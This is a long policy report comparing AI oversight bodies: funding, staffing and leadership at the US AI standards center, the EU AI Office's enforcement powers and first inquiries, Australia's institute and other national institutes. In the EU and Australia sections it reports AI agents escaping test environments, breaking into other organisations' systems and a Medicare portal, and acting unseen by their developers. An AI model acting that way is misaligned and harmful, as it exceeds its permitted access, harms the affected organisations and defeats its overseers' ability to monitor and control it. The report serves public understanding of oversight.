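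Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He offered an amendment for $100 million a year but withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte admitted that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. The cap could matter as much as the funding, because extra money is of limited use if the center can't hire enough experts.

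The Senate bill, S. 3952, is the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February. It would give NIST's director 90 days to establish the center and would set out its work in detail, from adversarial testing of AI systems to guidance on protecting them from hackers. The section that creates the center specifies no funding amount. It limits the center to assessing systems with public information or information that companies volunteer. It also rules out any new enforcement authority, so a developer could still refuse a test without penalty if the bill became law as introduced.

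Under the Senate bill, only the company and the center could have access to material the company marked as confidential. Companies would probably share more on those terms. But taken literally, the rule would shut out the experts from other agencies who now take part in evaluations, along with any White House official supervising the work. NIST's director could publish aggregated information that didn't identify its source, but that is much less useful to a customer who wants to know about a particular model.

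Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first, although their sponsors can introduce them again.

### Directors, reports and the White House

The center has had little stable leadership in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman became acting director while still running NIST, an agency with about 2,700 posts.

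The center stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The center may still be testing models, since it always did some of its work in private, but outsiders can't tell whether it is testing the most important ones, or testing them well.

The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, a White House official told the news site The Information, according to a Reuters summary that CNA carried on 12 October. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both to help manage the center about six months earlier. The official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

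In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in the article that ABC News published, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The informality could matter legally, because the 2026 spending agreement restricts how agencies reorganise their activities or reallocate money, and an informal request might not count as a reorganisation.

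Critics worry that the White House will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials will alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. These fears are reasonable, because no statute protects the findings and the center's new supervisors must also promote American AI. But the center's independence was already limited. Its directors answered to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss, and one of them lasted only days under that arrangement.

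Others argue that proximity to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The claim about prominence is plausible because the White House has influence that the center lacks, as its request over the British tests showed. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon. If the center finds something alarming, it may help to work near the people who can use such powers. There is less evidence that the move will bring in money, since the administration had already asked for $28 million by June, months before anyone reported the plan to move staff.

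Influence that depends on access to particular people can also disappear quickly. Cairncross lost his post in November, just over a month after the report that CAISSI officials would work under him. Engadget's *The Trump administration has replaced its cybersecurity chief* reports that the White House fired him after several large technology outages, though someone close to him told Politico that he had resigned. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him.

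The optimists and the critics may both be right. The center could gain influence within the government while the public learns less from it, and the end of its public reports already suggests this. Nobody has shown that the White House ordered the reports to stop. But if the center's new supervisors want to reassure critics, the simplest step would be to resume publishing results, including those that embarrass American companies.

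### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced another new body, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and the head of the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, then Susie Wiles and now Stephen Miller.

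The Force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious and public interest groups. It isn't meant to be a regulator, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* explains, and it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play. The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027. The Force will also look at how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better using its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

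That last task may be the most useful, because some of the Force's leaders run agencies with legal powers the center lacks. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can demand documents from companies and sue them over deceptive claims. But the announced leaders don't include anyone from the Commerce Department, so the unit that tests models has no obvious representative among them. The administration also hasn't explained who will check whether companies keep the voluntary promises they made at the White House in September.

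### What the elections may change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress takes office in January 2027.

The quickest effect will probably be on oversight. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent, so they could compel officials to explain why the center stopped publishing and who now directs its work. Democrats have signalled they will also examine whether AI companies disclose safety incidents. It is less clear who would lead the oversight. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

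Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. They plan to write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. This could get information to Congress faster, but a caucus can't compel a company to hand over its records.

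Passing new laws will be harder. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats have 56. They are also well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding restraints on AI. Democrats have a better chance of increasing the center's budget through annual spending bills, because Trump needs those bills to keep the government running and has to bargain over them.

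The most important test may be the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they were working on a draft framework that would give the center a legal basis, add safety provisions for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. That exchange is risky for people who want stricter oversight, because states could lose the power to impose binding rules while the federal center still had only voluntary access to models.

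Trahan has since been reworking the bill, according to Politico reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. These changes would address much of what a voluntary testing center can't do. But Obernolte has not agreed to them, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill would then be stronger as written but probably harder to pass, since it would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

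## The EU AI Office

Unlike the British institute and the US center, the EU AI Office can require developers to provide information about their general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gained the power to enforce the AI Act against model developers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But it has few specialists. Five days before the powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

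### Which developers have duties

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must write technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Some models also carry "systemic risk", which roughly means they could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, partly by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these extra duties.

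The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Until then, the Office has less power over these models than over newer ones, though the older models may have more users.

Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Signing is voluntary and reduces their administrative burden, but the legal duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

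### From a request to a fine

The Office's mildest formal power is the request for information under Article 91 of the Act, which it can use to demand documents or answers from a developer. In each request, the Office must state the purpose, list what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or incomplete reply, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

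If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the Office can require access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, or by other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine.

Article 93 lets the Office order a developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Such an extreme order could hurt a large developer more than a fine would, because the company could lose European customers while the order lasted.

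The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The percentage gives the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 7% maximum given in some accounts of the Office's powers applies to practices the Act bans, such as social scoring (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

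The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026). According to Mondaq, however, the power to conduct interviews and inspect premises applies only to AI systems that the Office alone supervises. These include products that a company builds on its own model, so a developer's own chatbot would usually qualify. The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and takes complaints from firms that build on other companies' models. Such tips are especially valuable to a small regulator, which can't monitor every company itself.

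The Office prefers to start by talking to developers. Before August, the European Commission described "technical compliance dialogues" as its "first tool of choice" and said this would not change. That is sensible with a developer that wants to comply, because engineers can clear up a misunderstanding much faster than lawyers can. It works less well when a developer is stalling. The Office can then use its formal powers, but only if it has enough staff to notice the stalling.

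### Budget and staff

The Office's budget is hard to compare with those of other institutions. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, puts it at €46.5 million but doesn't give the period it covers. If that were a yearly budget, it would come to about €370,000 for each of the roughly 125 people who worked there in autumn 2025, when job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. So the money either covered more than one year or paid for much besides salaries. The Office buys some of its expertise from contractors. For example, the European Commission has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of agents.

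The Commission announced the Office's structure in May 2024 and promised it more than 140 staff when it opened in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Voss, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the Office had about 85 staff in December 2024 and that only about 30 of them were implementing the AI Act. The Office reached 140 only in 2026, a total that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave Parliament in a written reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

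Most of the AI Office's staff don't examine frontier models. The European Commission lists six units, one of which promotes excellence in AI and robotics, and the staff include lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Virkkunen counted more than 40 people in the AI Safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The difference from Stan's count of 36 may come from the date or from who was included. By either count, Britain's institute has more than twice as many technical staff.

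The Office is still growing. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more people. In July 2026, Fortune reported that 38 additional staff would begin monitoring AI companies. The Office has also taken on other work. The 53 posts, for example, were meant for centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. It is therefore unlikely that all 38 will join the evaluators, which would double the size of that unit.

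Transformer's account of the hiring problem suggests that a larger budget would solve only part of it. Pay is an obstacle, since technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. But the Commission also requires its staff to be EU citizens, tries to keep a balance among 27 nationalities, and takes months to hire anyone, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The British institute can recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pay them more than ordinary civil servants. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

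The Office has still attracted some strong researchers, including one from Oxford and another from the British institute, but it has struggled to hire enough of them and to fill senior posts. In autumn 2025 it had neither a head of the safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has since appointed an adviser.

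### The call for 160 staff

Eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to raise enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The nonprofit Pour Demain proposed the same target in a report that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. Pour Demain's figure covers only the people who supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The similar figure of about 160 that the Office hoped to reach by the end of 2025 was for its entire staff.

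AI Founders argues that 36 officials can enforce the rules only selectively, mostly by following up complaints, and that systematic checks will become realistic once the team has about 80. The exact threshold is a guess, but the distinction matters because a regulator that relies on complaints learns about problems that outsiders can see, and outsiders can't see much of what happens inside an AI company.

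Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA gave a stronger reason for hiring in a separate open letter to the leaders of EU countries in November 2026, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises their argument that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The organisations want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. A lawyer can confirm that a company has filed its test results, but checking whether they are right requires an engineer with access to the model.

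The same letter asked the EU to use every power it has, up to fines and removal from the market. According to CERNAI, a centre at the University of Pavia, Russell and Yoshua Bengio had also signed a letter to the Commission's leaders calling for full use of these powers. More staff would not be enough if the Commission were unwilling to confront a large American company. Even if it were willing, it would struggle in court without good technical evidence.

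The target of 160 is fairly modest, given that Voss wanted more than 200 people implementing the rules in 2025. Going from 36 to 160 by the end of 2030 means adding about 28 people a year. The whole Office grew by about 55 between December 2024 and 2026, so it could probably meet the target at its recent pace if most new posts went to supervision. It is harder to say whether 160 would be enough, because nobody knows how quickly the need for supervisors will grow as models improve.

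### Enforcement so far

The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, both give this date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv reported the requests on the 26th. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen on the weekend of the 29th, quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

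More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Arab48 adds that Chinese firms were among them. The Commission didn't publish the names. The safety inquiry was probably smaller than the total suggests, since Euractiv links the figure of more than 30 to questions about copyright. Virkkunen said that the safety requests went to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Office had already been in close dialogue with others.

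The safety questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. The Office also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with the advice they get. Virkkunen later described outside testing of very capable models as a duty under the Act. A company can answer all of these questions in writing, and the Office then has to judge whether the answers are true.

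The Office sent the copyright requests to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A missing document is easy to spot, so the Office could pursue many companies at once without using much of its technical staff's time. By 9 November it had received replies to the August requests and was still analysing them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

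On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had affected Europe. Uuk reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about claims that newer models are technically harder to monitor.

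In July, officials said that both companies had reported incidents to the Commission, as the Act requires, before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Yet Virkkunen admitted in November that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, which is a reason for the Office to also examine how developers monitor their agents.

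Press accounts differ on when the investigation began. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported one in October, but the Office was then only requesting information. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company had been fined.

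Proceedings would raise a difficult legal question because the escapes happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, with some arguing that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This position helps explain why the Office asked which incidents had affected Europe.

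On the official's reading, the Office could punish an escape but couldn't supervise the test that led to it. A stronger argument relies on Article 55, which, according to KultureGeek, requires developers to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. Bloomberg's sources likewise said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts some research. If that argument succeeds, the Office could ask about a company's precautions before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, the most powerful regulator in the field will have little authority over models that companies keep for internal use, which are often their most capable.

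### Late standards and missing authorities

Other parts of the Act have already fallen behind schedule. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

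Legal 500 attributes the delay to two causes given in the Omnibus: harmonised standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Harmonised standards are agreed technical specifications that show companies how to meet a legal requirement. Without them, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law required, and in some countries there would have been no authority to ask. The 16-month delay was therefore reasonable, though AI capabilities can advance considerably in that time.

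The delay will also leave some systems outside the rules for much longer. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on whether the standards were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between another delay and confusion.

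Sixteen of the EU's 27 member states missed the August 2025 deadline to name their national authorities, according to Politico reporting relayed by the Russian news site 72news. More than a year later, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia still had not chosen any, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the countries responsible.

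None of this reduces the Office's powers over general-purpose models, because it enforces the rules for those models itself. But national authorities are supposed to supervise most of the products that companies build with the models, and the Office can't easily do that work for them. The Omnibus has already made the Office solely responsible for more AI systems, including many that run on very large online platforms and search engines. It also gave the Office powers to inspect companies and impose recurring penalties, and the Office will need staff to use those powers too.

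### What a compute threshold misses

The Act's rule for identifying the riskiest models has aged in a different way. It treats a model as posing systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, which are basic arithmetic operations. Training compute is a convenient measure, because a developer can estimate it before the model is finished and before anyone has tested it. When the EU wrote the rule, it was also a fairly good guide to ability. A common rule of thumb is

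C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, which puts it just below the threshold.

Developers can now get much more out of a finished model by using more compute when it runs. They can let it reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem, or divide the work among many copies. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token. If a company ran 1,000 copies of the model above and each produced a million tokens, this would take about 2 × 10^20 operations. That is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold, and none of it counts toward the threshold. Yet those copies might find a weakness in a computer network that a single short attempt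 would miss, as the British institute's warning about low-budget tests implies.

For now this is a limited problem with the leading developers, whose largest models are well above the threshold. It matters more for smaller models, especially those anyone can download, because their developers could avoid the extra duties while users supplied the additional compute. The threshold also ranks the models above it poorly, since two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do when given tools and time.

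The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its autonomy and the tools it can use, and Virkkunen maintains that the law can keep up with the technology. But the Commission would have to show what a smaller model can do when someone runs it with a large computing budget. That takes expensive tests and people who know how to run them, so the threshold's weakness adds work for a unit that is already short of staff.

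## Smaller national institutes

Most countries with an AI safety institute have no leading AI developer of their own, which makes it harder for them to see a model before its release. They also spend much less than Britain. Australia is the best-documented example of what a small budget buys, because senators have questioned ministers about the money and the government has released internal briefings under freedom-of-information law.

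### What Australia pays

Tim Ayres, Australia's industry minister, and Charlton announced the country's AI safety institute on 25 November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. When an interviewer asked Ayres what it would cost and how many people it would employ, he gave neither figure, according to a transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

Ministers announced a budget of A$29.9 million a week later, on 2 December, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). That is a four-year total. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' internal briefings, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), give A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* wrongly reported the total as an annual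 budget of almost A$30 million, about four times the real amount.

The institute's first financial year accounted for only A$3.5 million of the total, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. That leaves about A$26 million for the next three years, or nearly A$9 million a year. The permanent funding of A$7.9 million a year is about a tenth lower, even before inflation, but it should make it easier to offer people permanent jobs.

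If a technical specialist costs A$250,000 a year, including overheads, A$9 million would pay for 36 specialists and leave nothing for computing. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff.

David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why Australia's institute should get so much less than Britain's and Canada's. His complaint is much stronger for Britain than for Canada, whose institute gets C$10 million a year. Australia's averages about A$7.5 million a year over its first four years. The two dollars are close in value, so Canada's budget is about a third larger.

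### What Australia gets

The institute is a branch of the industry department, with four teams. One tests advanced AI systems, another tracks new capabilities and harms, a third advises government agencies and regulators, and the last handles their requests and checks whether they have acted on risks. The institute has no statutory powers and doesn't advise the public. The National AI Centre, a separate government body, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

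This is less than the government once planned. Dudley-Nicholson reports that the institute replaced an advisory body announced in 2024 that was expected to develop mandatory AI guardrails. Ayres told senators that the institute's capability would "evolve over time".

The department planned to start its own tests of frontier models by 30 April 2026, five months after the announcement. It first had to buy computer systems and recruit staff under ordinary public service rules, and it expected the summer holidays to slow both. It chose Kate Conroy, who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI, to run the branch. On deadline day, Kate Chaney, the MP who wrote the article in Pearls and Irritations, said the institute was still being set up.

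Australia's AI Safety Institute now lists in-house technical specialists, agreements with frontier AI companies, and partnerships with the country's signals intelligence agency and its national science agency, CSIRO. It also lists joint tests with other countries of AI in different languages and of the risk that agents will leak data or commit fraud. The institute credits these tests to Australia and its researchers in general, so they don't show what the new institute can do by itself.

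The institute's remit may be too wide for its size. The blog hey.paris quotes job advertisements that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI, and influence operations. Each area needs different experts. A team of a few dozen could do good work on one or two of them, but if it tries to cover them all, it will probably end up summarising other people's research.

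### The case for A$100 million a year

Chaney proposed raising the institute's funding to as much as A$100 million a year, more than eleven times the average it can expect over the next three years. Her argument is partly economic. She expects firms that test and certify AI to gather in countries with credible oversight, and she wants Australia to build its reputation before other countries take the lead. She also argues that regulators without good technical advice may be too cautious and crush a useful industry.

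The argument about regulators is stronger than the economic one. A regulator that can't tell a dangerous product from a harmless one has to restrict both or neither, and a few good testers could prevent expensive mistakes in either direction. The economic argument is harder to assess. Chaney cites an estimate that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030, but this covers AI as a whole, and most of the benefit might arrive whether or not the institute grows. An institute that has just hired its first testers would also find it difficult to spend A$100 million well straight away, because it would need several years to find enough good people.

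The case for more money strengthened after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal in June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports calls for more funding and staff at the institute and the Office of AI, which the government created in July to oversee the design of national AI standards.

The government responded in November by proposing a new regulator. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that companies offering frontier models in Australia would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and quickly disclose incidents in which their models misbehave. The regulator could impose large penalties, and the institute would supply technical expertise. The proposal depends on legislation that has not yet passed.

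A separate regulator has an advantage, since companies may speak more openly to testers who can't fine them. But the institute would then have to support the regulator as well as advise the rest of government, and both bodies would compete for the same scarce specialists. If the institute's budget stays at about A$9 million a year, the new law could leave it less time for its own tests.

A parliamentary committee has since recommended more funding for the institute, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". It suggests that companies training models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of institutes. That would cost Australia little, but the country would depend on evidence from foreign testers and would still need people who could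 judge it.

### Seven other countries

**Canada** launched its institute within its industry department in November 2024. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that the institute has C$50 million from the federal budget for 2024–2029, and calls this funding modest but stable. Part of the institute's work is funding research elsewhere. For example, it supports the Alignment Project, a British-led research grant programme.

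**Japan** set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations described the institute's funding as unclear. The institute has concentrated on how to design and carry out evaluations. Later that year it published a guide to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A guide suits a small institute because companies can use it without giving anyone access to their models.

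**South Korea** opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for a safety institute. That gives it more legal protection than the US center or the Australian branch, which their governments could close without repealing a law.

**Singapore** made its Digital Trust Centre, set up in June 2022 with a S$50 million grant, its national institute. The institute's reported annual budget is S$10 million, which is what the grant would provide each year if spread over five years, so the two figures may well describe the same money. By 2024 the centre had red-teamed a frontier model, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

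**India** announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that works through universities and other partners. The IndiaAI Mission hosts it, and the mission's safety strand has the 20 crore rupees described earlier. The hub model suits a country with many languages and strong technical universities, but it makes the institute's own capacity hard to distinguish from its partners'.

**France** set up an AI evaluation centre in July 2024, run by Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national testing laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations found the evaluation centre's funding unclear in 2024. In 2025 France created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA coordinates Inria, LNE, the national cybersecurity agency and other state experts, but is not a separate legal entity.

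**China** differs from the others because it has leading developers of its own. Its counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 and links existing universities and laboratories. That year, one member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI for managing the risks of frontier models. The laboratory might have done this work without the association.

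As in India, the budget of a national AI programme is not the same as the safety institute's budget. South Korea's government spends heavily on chips, computing and domestic AI models, but most of that money goes to building an industry rather than testing it. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary committee puts Singapore's investment in public AI research at more than A$1.13 billion through 2030. Singapore's safety institute gets about A$11 million a year, according to *Red warning light*, an article from the Australian research centre ADM+S. Over five years that is about A$55 million, roughly a twentieth of the research investment.

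### New bodies and new labels

Governments have broadly chosen between building a new body with its own staff and giving existing laboratories a new title. The Centre for Future Generations expects new bodies to be faster and more flexible. Britain's institute fits that expectation, having published a progress report 81 days after it was founded. But it also had £100 million and strong support from the prime minister, so its design doesn't fully explain its speed.

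Australia's new branch has its own staff but little of the freedom that helped Britain hire quickly. Ayres said the government was setting it up much like the British and Canadian institutes. All three sit within government departments, but the British institute can pay more than ordinary civil service salaries, while Australia's recruits go through the public service's established procedures.

Turning an existing laboratory into an institute is attractive to a government with A$10 million a year to spend, because the building, computers and payroll are already in place and some of the researchers may have worked together for years. Singapore's quick start suggests this can work well. The risk is that researchers keep their old projects and the host's priorities come first, so the new institute adds little testing.

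The two designs are difficult to compare by budget because a new body's budget has to cover almost everything it does, while a relabelled laboratory can draw on staff and equipment that another budget pays for. It would be more useful for governments to publish how many people evaluate advanced models full-time, and how many of them did so before the institute existed.

### Work that doesn't need early access

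Australian or Canadian tests of a model after its worldwide release could still inform the schools, banks and government departments that later decide whether to use products built on it. Most people encounter models through products that such organisations have chosen. The tests would come too late to change the decision to release the model, and in that respect the blog hey.paris is right that testing after release is "less prevention than documentation".

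Open-weight models are the easiest to study because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. An institute can test such a model for as long as it likes and retrain it to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The developer can't withdraw the copy if it dislikes the results. Institutes can lose access even to commercial models that have been released. According to the Australian Academy of Science, American export controls briefly cut off Australian researchers and companies from the most advanced models in June 2026. But an institute may learn little about the best closed models by testing open ones.

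Local languages are another good subject for small institutes to test. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in a language that was rare in its training data, and the developer may employ nobody who would notice. Native speakers can check this with an ordinary paid account. hey.paris suggests that Australia also test how systems handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local regulations. A company that sells worldwide has little reason to examine these closely, so a small institute could produce evidence that nobody else has.

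A small institute may get the most influence for its money in public services, because the government is the customer and can make testing a condition of purchase. Australia has set aside A$225.2 million over four years for AI in its own administration, including an assistant for public servants called GovAI Chat. That is about seven and a half times the safety institute's budget for the same period. According to iTnews, the government will release A$137.9 million of it only after a further business case and an assessment partway through the pilot. If the institute tested the assistant before that assessment, its results could affect the funding decision without any new law.

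The institute could also help protect older government computers. After the Medicare incident, the Home Affairs department ordered a review of systems across government, due by March 2027, to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. The institute could run released models against copies of those systems to see which weaknesses they find. These tests would miss weaknesses that only a more capable, unreleased model could find, but they would help the government decide which problems to fix first.

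## International networks and panels

Small institutes could get more from their budgets by sharing testing work. Since 2023 governments have set up several international arrangements for pooling evidence about AI, and in September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries called for a new international institution. The existing arrangements rely heavily on national institutes, and none of them can compel a company to do anything.

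### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China and India are not members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, report that the change reflected a "re-focus" of priorities. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The new name is accurate, because the members work out how to measure AI systems and each government decides for itself what to do about the results.

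The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), mentions no budget or staff for the network. Employees of the member institutes run its joint tests, so its capacity depends on how much time they can spare from their national work.

The network published its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, 20 months after its founding, or about five doublings at the current pace. The delay matters less than it would for a test result, because good advice on method goes out of date slowly. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get a model's best performance out of it, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

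Much of what the members agree on is elementary. The institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists practices such as deciding what a test is for before running it, describing the method so that others can repeat it, and estimating the uncertainty. The members had not agreed on how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than just the model. That is a large gap, since the incidents of 2026 involved agents using tools.

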